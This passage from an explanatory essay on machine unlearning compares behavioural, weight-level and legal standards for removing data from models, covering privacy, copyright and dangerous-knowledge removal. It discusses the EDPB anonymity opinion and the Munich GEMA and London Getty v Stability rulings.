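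If both models know an answer from the retain set, the advantage is zero. The comparison therefore measures only the additional knowledge that a retrained model lacks under the first premise, which is the right quantity for the argument.

If "behave alike" includes responding alike to further training, the second premise becomes much more plausible, but the third becomes harder to establish, because matching outputs are no longer enough to show it.

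## What each purpose of removal requires

Whether matching a retrained model's outputs is enough depends on why the developer wants the material removed and what outsiders can do with the model. Comparing two models after the same extra training shows what each had kept, but many people can only ask questions of the models they use and can't train them.

### When users can only ask questions

The behavioural standard is most suitable when a company offers an unlearned model only through a website, where users see its answers but not its weights. This assumes that the weights never change, that nobody outside the company has a copy of the original model, and that people chose what to delete without regard to that model's answers.

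A user asks a series of questions, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. Let $t$ be the whole conversation, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. If unlearned and retrained models' answers have the same joint distribution for every series of questions, then

$$P_{\text{unlearned}}(t\mid D_f,D_r)=P_{\text{retrained}}(t\mid D_r)$$

The forget set is missing from the right-hand side because retraining never uses it. The conversation is therefore equally likely whatever the forget set contained, and Bayes' rule gives

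$$P(D_f\mid t,D_r)=P(D_f\mid D_r)$$

Even a user who knows the entire retain set learns nothing about the forget set from the conversation. Other users may learn something about the deleted record from patterns in the retained data, but they would have learned just as much from a retrained model.

An approximate match still limits how much a user can learn about the forget set. Suppose the forget set is one medical record that has a 50% chance of saying "diabetic", and the two distributions of conversations satisfy the earlier inequalities with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$. Any conversation is then at most $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ times as likely under one version of the record as under the other, so the user's confidence that the record says "diabetic" can rise from 50% to at most 55%.

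Under these conditions, the contents of the hidden layers make no difference to users. The network could keep the unused airplane unit and a readable copy of every deleted photograph, and no series of questions would reveal them. It also needs to match the retrained model only in what the website displays. If users see the chosen class but not its probability, a network that gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 is as good as one that gives it 0.6.

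The guarantee requires a match across whole conversations. Matching the distribution of answers to each question separately is not enough, because the answers could still be correlated in a way that retrained models' answers are not. This best case is still mostly theoretical for language models, since none of the methods Cho and colleagues tested on TOFU came close to it.

### When outsiders can do more

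Some companies sell a model's representations, usually called embeddings, which customers use to search and compare documents. A customer who sent an airplane photograph to the network with the unused unit would receive the values (2, 1, 7) instead of (2, 1), and the last value is the original airplane score. The Bayesian argument still holds if $t$ includes the embeddings, but the embeddings and answers must then jointly match a retrained model's. Head distillation would fail this test because it leaves the original hidden layers in place.

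Other companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The answers must then match after every kind of training the service permits. The Korean experiment shows how a model can pass before training and fail afterwards. This could happen even if customers aren't trying to recover anything, and the developer's own updates could have the same effect. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on the retain set brought back the forgotten labels.

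A service can limit this risk by restricting the training. If customers can change only the last layer, they cannot recover information in an earlier layer unless it also appears in the last hidden layer.

Someone who downloads the weights can inspect them, probe every layer and train the model further in any way they choose. If the weights have the same distribution as a retrained model's, the data-processing argument shows that the model is protected against all of these, though not against a comparison with an old copy of it. Without that guarantee, a developer can only test the attacks that someone has thought of. A company that doesn't plan to release its weights also has to consider whether someone might steal them.

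When the goal is to remove a dangerous capability, even matching the retrained model's weight distribution may not be enough, because the retrained model may be dangerous too. The developer needs a limit on how much help the model gives, whatever a retrained model would do.

### Which standard fits which purpose

The privacy column of the table applies when a person wants their record's effect on the model undone. If they want nobody to learn the fact in the record, the developer must also check that the retrained model doesn't reveal that fact.

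| What outsiders can do | Privacy | Copyright | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question a fixed model | Answers have the same distribution as a retrained model's | Answers do not reproduce the protected work | Answers give too little help to matter, even with hostile prompts |
| See hidden-layer values too | Answers and values jointly have that distribution | Nobody can rebuild the work from the values | Nobody can read dangerous facts from the values |
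| Train the model further | Answers match after any permitted training | The work does not return after training on other material | Help stays below the limit after training that an attacker could afford |
| Download the weights | Weights have the same distribution as a retrained model's | The weights contain no recoverable copy | Help stays below the limit after any affordable attack, including added documents |
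| An output match is more than is needed if | The person only wants one fact withheld | The owner objects only to copies in the answers | The model already gives too little help |

Suppose a retrained model has never encountered a certain song, while the unlearned model knows who sang it and what it is about but can't reproduce the lyrics. Their outputs differ, but the owner of the lyrics has little to complain about, because copyright protects the words and not facts about them. Making the outputs match would mean removing harmless knowledge.

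A model that refuses every question about a person may protect that person's secrets better than a retrained model, which might infer them from other data. However, the refusals suggest that someone asked for the person's data to be deleted. An unlearned model that answered like a retrained one would not reveal that.

### Removing data and controlling answers

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing data from a model and controlling its outputs are separate tasks. A filter can stop a model from printing a record that is still in its weights, and a model retrained without the record may still infer its contents.

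They also separate a model's outputs from what people do with them. The same chemical explanation may help one reader pass an exam and another hurt someone, and changing the training data can't allow one use and prevent the other. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what generative models do. Developers may also need filters, limits on access and rules for users.

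The case that made the right to be forgotten famous was about controlling outputs. Aslam and colleagues recount that in 2014 Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain over search results that led to outdated information about his financial difficulties. Google had to remove the results, but it did not have to make its search engine identical to one that had never indexed the page. Doing so would have added little for someone worried about what strangers find when they search for his name.

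Filters work only while the developer controls the system around the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, so the difference between hiding information and removing it matters most for openly released models.

### Deletion as confidentiality or control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two definitions of deletion that apply to any system handling people's data, including those with no model to retrain. They call the older one, by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, deletion as confidentiality. It requires the company's internal state and everything other people see to be nearly the same whether a person gives the company data and later deletes it or never gives the company any data.

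This definition is too strict for a social network. If a woman posts a photograph and deletes it a week later, her friends have already seen it, so their experience differs from what it would have been if she had never posted it. The network would violate the definition even if it erased the file completely.

Cohen and colleagues propose deletion as control, which lets the company use the data freely until the person deletes them. It works roughly as follows:

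1. Take everything that other people actually sent to the company, including the comments they wrote about the photograph.
2. Imagine running the company's system on those messages alone, without anything from the woman who deleted her data.
3. The company complies if its actual state after the deletion could have come from this imagined run, with random choices that are about as likely as the real ones.

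The friends' comments can stay, even though the friends would not have written them without the photograph. Like retraining, the imagined run leaves out one person's data, but it keeps other people's reactions as they were, whereas Chourasia and Shah wanted to remove deletion requests that the deleted record had influenced. Control suits someone who wants to withdraw a contribution, while confidentiality suits someone with a secret that other people's reactions might expose.

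A company can also satisfy deletion as control without making its model resemble a retrained one. Cohen and colleagues prove that a company can do this by publishing a series of models that is differentially private as a whole. Each person's data then have so little effect on the published models that the company can delete the stored record and leave the current model unchanged. The guarantee applies to each person separately, so if 10,000 of 50,000 people delete their data, the model may still benefit from what those people had in common, and it could differ noticeably from one trained on the other 40,000.

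Xu and Strohmer avoid comparison with a retrained model in another way. Their criterion measures how much the model's output reveals about whether an example came from the retain set alone or from a mixture of retained and forgotten data. If the mutual information between the output and the example's source is close to zero, the forgotten records no longer have a distinctive effect on the outputs. They prove that a retrained model also meets this criterion if its outputs change smoothly enough with its inputs. Like the other output tests, the criterion gives no direct assurance about hidden layers unless the auditor applies it to them.

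### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. According to the opinion, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer did not design the model to reveal that data. National authorities therefore have to assess each model individually.

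A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person whose data helped train it, that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether or not on purpose. The authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

The test therefore depends on access, as in the table. The EDPB accepts that authorities may require less testing for an internal model that only employees can use than for one released to the public. But the assessment must also cover direct access to the model and possible leaks or unintended uses. Measures that affect only outputs may make it harder to obtain data through queries, but no harder to extract it directly from the model. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists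 those attacks.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model is often cheap, so it would probably count as a reasonably likely means of recovering a person's data. The opinion's list of attacks, which includes membership inference and reconstruction, doesn't explicitly mention fine-tuning, but the list is not meant to be complete.

Matching a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for anonymity. A model retrained without one patient's record may still reproduce another patient's, so it would not be anonymous. An unlearned model might differ from the retrained one in many harmless ways and still be anonymous because nobody could obtain personal data from it.

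The opinion also separates what a model contains from how the developer made it. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the regulation no longer applies to running the model, and that the earlier violation should not make running it unlawful. The unlawfully used data may still have influenced every weight, so a person who objects to that use would get less from the anonymity test than from retraining without the data.

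The opinion is about when the law covers a model, and it doesn't specify exactly what a developer must do when someone asks for erasure. But CNIL connects the two questions by saying that the right to erasure can apply to a model if personal data can be extracted from it.

### Song lyrics in a language model

In copyright cases, the question is whether a model contains a copy of a work. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour in November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*).

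GEMA's lawyers had asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. They used the models 4 and 4o without web search, and the chatbot returned altered versions of the lyrics. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised the songs' lyrics.

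The Regional Court of Munich I held that a memorised text is a reproduction under German law if the model's parameters fix it in physical form and someone can make it perceptible, even indirectly. Nobody has to find a separate block of data containing the song. In Taylor Wessing's translation, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models", and the details of how memorisation works can remain open.

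The order prohibits copies in the model separately from copies in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A filter could block copies in the answers but would not remove those in the model. On this view, the law may require changes to the weights even if users can only ask questions, which is more than an owner who cares only about the answers would need.

The court inferred what the weights contained from the models' outputs. This inference is sound when a model produces a long, distinctive text that was not in the prompt. A model's failure to produce a text is much weaker evidence that the weights don't contain it, as the converted Korean model showed. If OpenAI altered its models until they answered like models that had never trained on the songs, GEMA would lose this kind of evidence, but a copy might remain in the weights. The judgment's headnotes do not settle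 whether lyrics that return only after fine-tuning count as something that can be made perceptible.

Matching a retrained model could also be insufficient if the forget set is too small. According to the judgment, models tend to reproduce text that appeared on many websites. If a developer deleted one file of lyrics and retrained, the new model could still learn the song from other copies in the training data.

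OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's objection that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that users can simply call up. The case still had no final decision at the end of July 2026, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*.

On 31 July, the same Munich chamber ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court again found a reproduction in the model as well as in the output. That judgment was not yet final either.

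American courts have not always needed to decide whether a model's weights are copies, and the court in Kadrey v. Meta, a case about books, did not analyse the question. According to Taylor Wessing, memorisation came up only because a model that recites books might harm the market for them. If market harm is the test, controlling the model's answers may be enough.

### Photographs in an image generator

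A week before the Munich judgment on lyrics, the High Court in London dismissed Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its photographs (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025).

The two courts answered slightly different questions. In Munich, GEMA argued that the models contained its lyrics and submitted their answers as evidence. In London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, whatever its finished weights contained, because making the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. It had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom.

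The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an infringing copy must be a copy. She relied partly on evidence from an expert, Professor Brox, according to *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025). Brox compared the training collection, at about 220 terabytes, with a 3.44-gigabyte file of weights. The collection is about 64,000 times larger, so the weights could not store all of it.

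The calculation doesn't rule out that the weights store some of it. A file of 3.44 gigabytes has room for more than 30,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each, and Song and colleagues hid hundreds of thousands of bytes in a much smaller network without much loss of accuracy. The court didn't need to investigate this because Getty had not claimed that the weights contained any photograph. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about what image generators retain and does not directly contradict the Munich court's findings about nine songs.

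The judge also drew on an earlier case, Sony v Ball, for the principle that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. If that principle applies to models, a developer could use unlearning to stop a model from infringing, without showing that it matches a retrained one. The developer would still have to show that the weights no longer contained the copy, and matching a retrained model's outputs might not be enough to show that.

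In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ, and noted that no court had considered it for an AI model. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

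If Getty's reading prevails, a model could infringe because of how its developer made it, even if nobody could recover a photograph from it. Unlearning would then probably not remedy the infringement, since the altered model would still have been made from the one trained on Getty's photographs. Another developer might reach exactly the same weights without infringing, by using only licensed photographs.
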